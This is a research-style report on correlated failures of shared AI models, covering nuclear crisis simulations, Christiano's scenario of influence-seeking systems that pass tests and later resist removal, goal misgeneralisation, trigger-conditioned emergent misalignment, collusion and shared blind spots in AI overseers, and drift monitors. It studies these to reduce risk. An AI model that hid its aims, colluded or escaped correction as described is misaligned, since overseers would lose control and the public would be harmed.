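Jensen and colleagues compared models in pairs and found that 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers in the escalation scenarios. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was against it. A model's country of origin did not reliably predict its advice. DeepSeek and GLM, both Chinese, gave the most similar answers on escalation and recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended them least often.

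None of these studies measured shared error. A score of 0.41 could mean that several models understood the crisis or that they made the same mistake. Jo and colleagues showed with benchmark questions that whether agreement is excessive also depends on the baseline. A direct test would need scenarios in which the experimenters know the truth and the models do not, such as a military exercise that looks like an invasion. Famous cases like the 1983 alarm would not work, because the models' training data includes how those cases ended.

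### Human advisers share mistakes too

Human advisers are not independent of one another either, since officers often attend the same staff colleges, learn the same doctrine and read the same intelligence reports. Payne draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described in 1976 how leaders' biases distort their view of a rival's intentions and can turn harmless beginnings into spirals of hostility. In Jervis's analysis, leaders before the First World War systematically underestimated their opponents' resolve, so rivals can evidently make the same mistake without sharing software.

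The useful comparison is therefore between models and people, but there is little evidence on it. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which language models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. This finding is a reason for caution, but it does not show whether models or experts would misread a real crisis more often.

Models might also help by suggesting options that tired staff miss. Elbaum and Panter point out that planners could run many more simulations with models than with people alone. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may instead receive computer-generated menus that leave out creative responses. In a small test, Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and propose their own. The models did so in 40 of 136 responses, but mostly combined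 the listed options or added conditions to them. Conditional offers can still be valuable in a negotiation.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

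- The United States said in May 2026 that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.
- Russia said in its report to the same 2026 treaty conference that human judgement plays a decisive role.
- China's white paper of November 2025 called for human control of all relevant weapons systems. In 2024 its president, Xi Jinping, had joined President Biden in affirming human control over nuclear use.
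- Britain and France made commitments in 2022, India did so in February 2026, and Pakistan supports the principle.

Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The seven states have not agreed on definitions or on limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and the major powers are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* described the Biden–Xi statement as a sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of a meeting, not an agreement.

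If governments keep these promises, no machine will launch nuclear weapons on its own, which removes the most dangerous form of flash war. The promises offer less protection against a shared misjudgement, which could enter earlier, through the warnings, summaries and options that a leader receives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will first take on a larger role here, in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. It notes that better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage hazards such as people trusting AI output too readily.

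The American, British and French commitments cover actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. But an officer might satisfy that wording by approving a model's summary with no independent way to check it. It is also hard to tell from outside how far countries have brought AI into their nuclear systems. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had to rely on technical, media and industry reports to compare China, India and the United States, because official positions on the subject are unclear. It is even harder to establish whether rival staffs use related models.

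## Could a joint failure lead to lasting loss of human control?

A joint failure could cause a lasting loss of control only if people could not repair, replace or switch off the systems afterwards. That might happen because the systems resist, or because society can no longer run without them. Nobody has observed either on a large scale. The arguments that it could happen rest partly on laboratory evidence about how AI systems behave in new conditions, and partly on guesses about a far more automated future.

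### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The best-known version is the second part of "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It concerns influence-seeking systems, meaning AI systems that act in ways that increase their own power or resources. The story has six steps.

1. Training tries out a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these will seek influence, because doing the task well is a good way to gain it.
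2. Developers struggle to weed these systems out. If they favour systems that seem harmless, then seeming harmless becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system.
3. For a while the systems gain influence by being useful, for example by earning money for their owners or giving reasonable policy advice. A few misbehave openly, such as an automated company that takes the money and runs. People fix these small failures, and so may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them.
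4. Businesses, police forces and armies automate until society could not recover if much of the automation failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, because they might gain more by controlling what remains after a catastrophe.
5. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack makes a few systems fail. Their failures disrupt others, and more and more systems face conditions unlike their training. Frightened people also make mistakes.
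6. When the crisis ends, capable influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably can't get rid of them.

Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect. But in the discussion that followed, he wrote that in his median scenario people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The argument needs several premises, and they are of different kinds.

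| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Training produces some influence-seeking systems | Misaligned goals |
| These systems behave well enough to pass tests | Misaligned goals |
| Essential services cannot run without AI | Dependence |
| One shock disrupts many AI systems at about the same time | Dependence |
| Enough influence-seeking systems exploit the crisis | Misaligned goals |
| People cannot regain control afterwards | Both |

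The premises about dependence are enough to explain a severe breakdown, which could kill many people. But a broken system does not stop engineers from fixing it. The loss of control could become permanent if the premises about goals also hold. Those premises make distribution shift less central, because the fifth step combines systems that malfunction in unfamiliar conditions with systems that still work as usual and exploit the confusion, and the premises about goals concern the second kind.

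### Why would the systems act together?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned this part of the scenario. He suggested that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another to prevent it. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. Countries might not recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate.

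Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that close coordination may not be necessary. He pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves at around the same time. He thought most leaders today refrain from coups mainly because they would gain little. Ngo answered that much depends on how powerful each system is. Systems about as powerful as companies would find it hard to cause a catastrophe while others opposed them, but systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily.

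Joint action could be easier for copies of the same model, although Ngo and Dai did not discuss this. Copies with the same flaw might react to a war or disaster in the same way without communicating, much as Waymo's cars all stopped and requested help. But copies that each sought influence for themselves could fight one another.

Bad behaviour can spread between agents without the agents planning it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a simulation where they had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they were given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from it, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. This suggests one way the failures in Christiano's fifth step could multiply if agents take over each other's unfinished work.

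A later commenter found the story too vague to be convincing because it leaves out what the failing systems do and whether they would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for the damage to be permanent. Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, thought the essay should have made clear that the AI systems end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that this mattered, but expected control to fail before any robot army could defeat a united humanity. Shulman also imagined AI systems taking over some countries while people stay in charge of others, in which case the loss of control could be lasting without being worldwide.

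### Skilled systems with the wrong aim

The premise that training can produce unintended goals has some experimental support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

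This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities under distribution shift but uses them to pursue the wrong aim. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has two parts. The agent must earn little reward in the new conditions, and its behaviour must fit the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an unoptimised routine. If τ is the sequence of situations and actions, the second part is

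p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, where each side is the probability of that sequence under one of the two explanations.

Langosco and colleagues identified two conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to competently pursue the wrong goal in a new environment. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work there, and there must be a proxy, an easier aim such as "go right", that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it later. The researchers expect both conditions to be common in practice.

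In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the original training levels already varied a lot in layout, and that variety did not help, so developers have to know which feature to vary.

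Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to Christiano's concern. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. It had learned to value keys for their own sake. A system could come to value influence in a similar way, since influence is useful for many goals, but a maze experiment is very weak evidence about that.

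Language models can learn proxies too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, and its behaviour also changed on kinds of data not in the training set. Every training answer was correct, so checking the data for errors would not have revealed the problem.

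Some fine-tuned models behave well until a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another test, the fine-tuning data were 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it had to answer in a code template.

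These experiments used an older model and deliberately harmful data, and a few nasty answers are far from a plan to gain power. But the experiments do support the premise that a system can pass standard tests and misbehave later. An event that put the same cue into thousands of conversations could then change the model's behaviour in all of them at once.

Models trained separately may also misgeneralise in similar ways. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one trait at a time, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the side effects on 23 others. When they fine-tuned on examples, a model's side effects correlated at 0.71 with those in the other two models tested. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training with reinforcement learning instead produced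 a noticeably different pattern of side effects. Developers who train their models in similar ways could therefore give them the same unwanted tendencies. But two of the three models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, which may account for some of the similarity.

### Why incompetence is easier to recover from

A model that becomes incompetent under distribution shift mostly causes malfunctions. For example, a confused program for allocating hospital beds might send patients to the wrong wards until staff take over. A program that had competently learned the wrong aim, such as keeping every bed full, might find ways around the staff's corrections. It could take harmful actions on purpose because they serve its aim, without any wish to hurt people. Langosco and colleagues argue that such an agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas incompetence causes only accidents.

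Accidents like the underestimated storm can still be enormous. But an incompetent system does not work against the people trying to repair it, so it is less likely to cause a lasting loss of control.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into two parts:

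error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can be divided into bias, which is consistent, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of models' errors as the models took more steps of reasoning or action. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

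For a shared model, that would be partly good news, because random errors by separate copies tend to average out.

The conclusion attracted strong criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that the paper measures what share of errors are random, not how harmful they are. A highly capable system could make very few errors, nearly all of them random, and still pursue a dangerous goal. RobertM also notes that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The paper's team agreed in a reply that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments do not show which explanation of the pattern is right.

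The tests also used ordinary benchmarks and models no longer at the frontier, such as Claude Sonnet 4. A shared shock could make errors more consistent, as unprecedented storms did for the five copies of FourCastNet.

### Do safety methods fail under the same conditions?

Developers combine several methods to keep AI safe, hoping that one will work where another fails. As with the ten hospital models, the benefit depends on how far the methods share weaknesses.

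Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which of seven alignment techniques could fail under each of seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, in money or performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- AI systems collude with one another.
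- Someone creates the conditions for emergent misalignment, by accident or on purpose.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Cost, collusion |
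| AI feedback | Another AI judges the outputs using written principles | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Early pretence; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal signals linked to ideas such as honesty | All except early pretence and dangerous generalisation |
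| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act on its own | Early pretence, emergent misalignment, hard checking, dangerous generalisation; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined work | All except cost and dangerous generalisation |

The three cheapest training methods at the top of the table share almost all their weaknesses, because they all adjust a model after the same kind of initial training. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well because, in theory, only dangerous generalisation could defeat both, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques, more than any other condition does. It is also the condition closest to distribution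 shift, since it arises in situations that alignment training did not cover.

The table shows where methods might fail together, but not how likely that is. Two methods could share a weakness and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and they are less optimistic in parts of the text than in the table. They warn that AIs working on separate parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, and they count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI. They also leave out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a misaligned system.

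#### Overseers with the same blind spots

Dung and Mai note that AI feedback can work even when the judge and the model it judges start from the same trained model. But such a judge may share the model's blind spots, as the experiments with AI judges already suggested. Unlike collusion, shared blind spots don't require systems that in some sense intend to work together against their overseers.

A shared shock makes this worse because it changes the inputs of the overseer and the model at once. If both treat an unfamiliar emergency as routine, the overseer will approve the wrong action and record nothing unusual. An overseer closely related to the model can still be useful if it has better information or an easier task.

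Correct training labels do not guarantee an honest overseer either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an AI that learns to label computer code from a human engineer's labels. If all the training labels are correct, the AI could learn either to give the correct label or to predict the engineer's label. The two policies behave identically until someone submits code designed to fool the engineer. An AI that learned to predict the engineer's label would then repeat the engineer's mistake.

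### Many crises, or no single culprit

Humans could also lose control without any AI system having a hidden plan. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) considers a future in which no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. He argues that AI causes several kinds of harm in this future, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment, and that these harms make one another worse. In his argument, they together become large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

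Responding to one crisis uses up people and money that the next one needs, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken governments, while wealthy people who could push for change are protected from much of the harm. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. A joint failure of shared models could make crises even harder to respond to by causing several emergencies in the same week.

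Bales sees three ways such a weakened society could suffer permanent harm. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. Competition could push institutions to hand decisions to AI systems until those systems run most of society in ways that serve people badly. An AI could also take over more easily than in a healthy society, because it would already hold more power and meet less organised resistance. The third route still requires a power-seeking AI, but a less capable one could succeed.

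Bales claims only that a joint failure leading to lasting loss of human control is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on harms and sets aside AI's benefits. He acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents worse ones. Most crises in history have ended, and his argument that the loss of control could be permanent depends mainly on who or what holds power by the end of the crisis.

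*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes stories in which no single person or institution is to blame. In one, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those people can't find work and turn to theft, and the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate. The arrests then appear to confirm the algorithm's predictions.

Their larger story, "The Production Web", begins with software that helps managers. Variants of it spread through nearly every industry, and companies that keep human workers lose to those that automate fully. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another until they no longer need people as workers or customers. These companies use up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need. By then people depend on them for basic goods, so shutting the companies down could cause years of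 hardship and perhaps famine.

This story involves no sudden shock, and no individual AI has to hide its aims, so it shows a way to lose control without the kind of joint failure that Christiano describes. Critch and Russell offer it as an illustration and do not estimate how likely it is. Much of the story depends on governments failing to act for years while the harm grows.

In another of their examples, popularity itself creates a distribution shift. A chatbot gives good advice in a trial with separate individuals, and then more than half of people in their twenties start using it. Groups of friends are all advised to get away from sources of stress, encourage each other, and leave their jobs or colleges together. The trial had not included groups of friends. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system's behaviour should depend on how many copies are running, and should usually become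 more cautious as the number grows.

### Is "distribution shift" an empty explanation?

Some researchers doubt that distribution shift explains much about catastrophes. The objection comes from an online exchange and is almost certainly Ngo's, since the reply thanks him as "Richard". He argued that an AI system that causes a catastrophe will not have caused one in training, so the catastrophe counts as a distribution shift by definition. He also pointed out that everything in the real world shifts all the time. Humans became dangerous to other species because of their intelligence, which also led them to change their own surroundings. Part of this happened after they left the places where they evolved, but the change of location explains little.

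The reply was that some failures involve no distribution shift. A system that does harm in use may have behaved the same way in training without anyone recognising the behaviour as harmful, which is a failure of evaluation. It is therefore not true by definition that every failure involves a shift, but the term remains very broad, because after any disaster an investigator can find some way in which conditions differed from training.

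To be useful, the concept must predict which changes will cause failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a definition narrow enough to do this for misgeneralised goals. Under this definition, a system is at risk if almost none of the situations it meets in training separate the proxy from the true goal, but almost all of those it meets in use do. In CoinRun, this predicts that moving the coin will cause failures and that rearranging the platforms will not, which fits the results.

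*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) successfully predicted how fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples would affect its responses to other prompts. Before fine-tuning, it measured how far various prompts were from those examples in the model's internal activity. The more distant prompts later produced less misaligned behaviour, with a strong correlation in all twelve settings tested. If good behaviour also fades with distance from the training examples, safety training would be weaker in unfamiliar conditions, but this experiment did not test that.

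It is harder to predict how training one trait will affect another. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning, and its best forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35. Repeating the fine-tuning on other models gave much better predictions. For now, developers learn more about generalisation from experiments than from reasoning.

To be testable, a prediction about joint failure must name the event, the error it will cause and roughly what share of deployments will make that error. It should also name similar deployments that the event will leave unaffected, so that researchers can compare the two groups. Christiano's scenario specifies none of these, so a collapse after almost any shock could seem to confirm it. Researchers can still test its premises separately, and they have begun to test the claim that systems can pass tests and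 still pursue the wrong aim.

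## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Organisations can test a model before a shock, watch for changes during it, and hand work to people or other models when the first model fails. Each measure requires money or staff time, or reduces accuracy. Several also work less well when many organisations need them in the same week.

### Testing on conditions absent from training

A stress test puts a system in conditions much harsher than normal. In the cleanest kind, testers remove one type of event from the training data and test the model on it, as the cyclone experiment did with strong storms. Retraining a frontier model for every test would cost far too much, so testers need substitutes for the removed events, such as events that happened after training, an invented disease or a fictional change in the law.

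Developers run most tests before they release a model. A customer can add its own instructions and documents, but it sees only its own results. The test that would reveal correlated failure is one in which a regulator gives many firms the same scenario and checks whether they all make the same mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for finance by the end of 2026.

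No list of scenarios can be complete. Suppose a model passes 300 scenarios chosen at random from a large collection. A model that fails 1% of the collection would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300, so testers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But this confidence doesn't extend beyond the collection, which contains only scenarios that somebody thought of. The number of combinations is also a problem, because twenty conditions that can each be present or absent combine in more than a million ways.

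An organisation can partly avoid the problem by testing how it would cope if its model failed, whatever the cause. A hospital, for example, can rehearse a week of wrong answers from its model without first guessing which disease will cause them.

### Noticing a change

A drift test compares a sample of earlier inputs with a sample of recent ones and estimates how easily chance could explain the difference. Suppose a hospital's model used to receive notes of 10, 20 and 30 words, and today's notes have 70, 80 and 90. One common measure of the difference is the energy distance:

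energy distance = 2 × (average gap between samples) − (average gap within the old sample) − (average gap within the new sample)

The average gap is 60 words between an old note and a new one, and 13.3 words between two notes in the same sample. The energy distance is twice the first gap minus twice the second, or 120 − 26.7 = 93.3.

A permutation test then splits the six notes into two groups of three in every possible way. Of the 20 splits, only the original and its mirror image give a distance as large as 93.3. If nothing had changed, a distance this large would occur 10% of the time, which is the p-value. With four equally distinct notes on each side, it would be about 3%. Real monitors use much larger samples, convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and test only a random sample of the possible splits.

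A low p-value shows that something changed, but the change may be harmless. With a million inputs, the test will detect differences too small to matter. It can also miss the most dangerous changes. If a new law reverses the correct answer to a question that people ask as often as before, the inputs and the model's answers will look the same, even though the answers are now wrong. Catching that error requires someone to check the answers against the new law.

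Monitoring would be more useful if someone pooled the results. One hospital can see that its own inputs have changed, but a developer with access to all its customers' traffic could see the same change at thousands of organisations. Confidentiality agreements may limit that access.

#### The Stability Monitor

A different kind of monitor checks whether the model itself has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends a fixed set of prompts to a model every few hours, using 800 short requests per round. The system calculates the energy distance for each prompt, adds up the distances, and uses a permutation test to compare the total with what chance would produce. It combines evidence from successive rounds because testing each round separately would eventually raise a false alarm.

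Leshin and colleagues tested it by changing models they hosted themselves. In the next round, it detected a different model family, a new version, different software for running the model and lower numerical precision. A small reduction in the randomness of the output took 18 rounds to detect.

They also monitored several companies running the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every round detected a change at DeepInfra, but none did at Moonshot, the model's creator. A month later the system flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Copies of one model can therefore behave differently, although these results do not show whether they make different errors.

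Because its prompts never change, Stability Monitor can detect a bad update but not a shift in inputs caused by a new disease or a war. It could still help investigators tell the two apart. If a hospital's results change while the answers to the fixed prompts stay the same, the cause is more likely to be a change in the hospital's inputs than a change in the model.

### Asking people for help

A model can decline to answer when it is uncertain and pass the case to a person. This works only if the model detects its own uncertainty and the person has time to review the case.

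Suppose a hospital's model reads 200 scans a day and passes 2% of them, or four scans, to a radiologist. At ten minutes each, they take 40 minutes. The radiologist has four spare hours a day, enough for 24 scans, so the safety margin seems wide.

A new disease then makes the model unsure about 40% of scans. It now passes 80 a day to the radiologist, which would take more than 13 hours to read. The radiologist reads 24 a day, so the queue grows by 56 a day, and after five days 280 patients are waiting. If no other hospital were affected, this one could send scans to its neighbours, but a shared shock fills their queues too. Waymo's remote staff fell behind in the same way during the San Francisco blackout.

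The hospital would do better to choose between two options before the shock. It could hire enough radiologists for the worst week, but it would then have twenty times the capacity it needs on an ordinary day. Or it could limit the model to passing on 12% of scans, the most that the radiologist can read, and choose those where a mistake would do the most harm. The model would then have to decide the other 28% itself, despite being unsure.

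### Paying for different models

Using several models limits how many organisations one flaw can affect, but usually some organisations must then give up the best model. If the best model is right 95% of the time and the next best 92%, moving 500,000 of a million decisions to the second causes about 15,000 extra errors in ordinary conditions. Each extra model also needs its own contract, tests, instructions and staff training. Having three models vote on every decision costs roughly three times as much to run as using one, and accuracy improves less because the models share some errors.

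Financial regulators already favour diversity among cloud vendors. According to Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, regulators and risk officers see dependence on a few technology suppliers as an obstacle to resilience. A second cloud vendor protects against an outage at the first, but both may offer the same AI model. The number of vendors can therefore overstate the diversity of models, and different models also share some errors.

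#### Can one dataset produce independent models?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how much independence a developer can get from a single dataset. The developer must produce k models that are each accurate, and wants to avoid cases where all k are wrong about the same person. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that is wrong about a given person. If the developer trained each model on a separate dataset, the chance that all k were wrong about that person would be qᵏ. For three models and a q of 5%, that is one in 8,000.

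Whether one dataset can do nearly as well depends on the source of the errors, and some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one job applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but excellent qualifications. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. If that happens, every model may reject the group's members, however many models the developer trains. Reducing the chance of such a gap to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, whatever the training method, the dataset must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to reduce the chance of joint failure to γ.

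Other errors come from chance details of training, such as the random starting values, and training again on the same data can then help. The proof requires a method that is stable in a particular sense. If the developer fixes the random choices and draws two fresh datasets, the two resulting models must agree about any given person except with a probability of at most ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

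chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With a q of 5%, a ρ of 0.01% and three models, the limit is about 0.13%. That is a strong guarantee, but this much stability could require tens of millions of times as much data as ordinary training. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to divide the data and train each model on its own part, unless the developer needs the stability for another reason. A model trained on only part of the data will usually be less accurate.

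The paper's appendix covers models built on the same foundation model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foundation model has a blind spot, in which case a model built on it is wrong about a particular person 90% of the time. Otherwise the error rate is 1%. Three models built on separate foundation models would all be wrong roughly 0.1% of the time, but three built on the same one would all be wrong roughly 7.3% of the time. Repeating only the final stage of training generally cannot remove a blind spot in the shared foundation model.

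These proofs concern yes-or-no decisions, and they assume that the people a model is used on resemble those in its training data. A new disease breaks that assumption. It is like a group absent from the training data, so collecting more of the same data would not help.

### The case for one model

A widely used model gets more scrutiny than a less used one, and its developer can repair every copy with one fix. Suppose a flaw causes one error per hospital per month, and staff notice and report one error in 50. A single hospital would take about four years to produce its first report. A thousand hospitals using the same model would produce about 20 reports a month, enough to reveal a pattern if someone collects them.

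This advantage can outweigh the danger of a shared failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, a shock has a 10% chance of breaking any given model. If 1,000 hospitals take two days to produce enough reports to identify the fault, a group of 100 would take 20 days. In both cases, the developer needs another five days to fix it.

| | One shared model | Ten models, 100 hospitals each |
|---|---|---|
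| Expected number of broken models | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hospitals affected by each break | 1,000 | 100 |
| Days until repair | 7 | 25 |
| Expected days of use of a broken model, summed over hospitals | 700 | 2,500 |

On average, the shared model does less than a third as much harm, but it also has a 10% chance of failing at all 1,000 hospitals for a week. It is the better choice if patients recover from the errors and neighbouring services can cope. Its lower average harm is a weak reason to choose it if a week of simultaneous failure would overwhelm the whole health system.

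The case for one model therefore depends on quick detection, reversible harm, and a developer who knows what the fix should be. Developers usually know this after a software bug, but in the first weeks of a new disease, nobody may know the correct answers yet. Scrutiny also helps less with unfamiliar conditions, since a million users can find the flaws that appear in ordinary work without ever meeting the conditions that would expose other flaws.

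### Keeping people able to take over

A manual fallback works only if people can still do the job. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

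New staff may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. The experiment measured learning over one short session, so it can't show how years of AI use would affect someone's ability to take over in an emergency.

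Regular practice without AI should slow the loss of skill. For example, a hospital might have its doctors perform one procedure in ten unaided. If the AI improves results, those patients will get slightly worse care so that others are safer in an emergency. A hospital also needs written procedures, paper forms and enough trained people on each shift, all of which look wasteful in a normal year.

European law makes this preparation more important. Reed and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to suspend them when they have reason to think a risk exists. A shared shock could require many organisations to switch off the same model in the same week. Those without a working fallback would have to choose between stopping the service and using a model they no longer trust. The EU has since revised the Act's timetable, according to Morrison Foerster's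 *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

### What the rules require

None of the main rules in force or planned in Europe, Britain and the United States appears to require anyone to measure how many organisations depend on the same model. European financial regulation comes closest, because authorities use it to collect information about shared suppliers.

#### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its definition of systemic risk covers significant harm that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which seems to include a shared failure.

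But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) interprets this to mean that the most advanced models must pose a markedly higher risk than others. A weakness that old and new models share might therefore not count, however widely it spreads. The paper argues that the Act focuses too much on single models, whereas research on financial crises focuses on how institutions affect one another.

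The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Correlated failure is not on the list, though developers could include it because they must also consider other kinds of risk. Hacker and colleagues propose adding a category for several models failing in similar ways at once.

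#### DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services, which identify the suppliers that support critical or important functions (Morgan Lewis, *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers*, 2025). Regulators can therefore see when many banks depend on one company. European regulators used the registers to choose which suppliers to oversee directly (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

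It may be hard to see that two banks depend on the same model, because they may buy from different software firms that both use it. One criterion for designation is whether suitable alternatives exist, but a rival's model could be a good substitute during an outage and still make the same errors.

The regulators designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. On 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

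#### The British regime

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms in October 2025 showed this danger, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts. Designated suppliers must assess their own resilience every year, test how they would handle various scenarios and rehearse their response to incidents.

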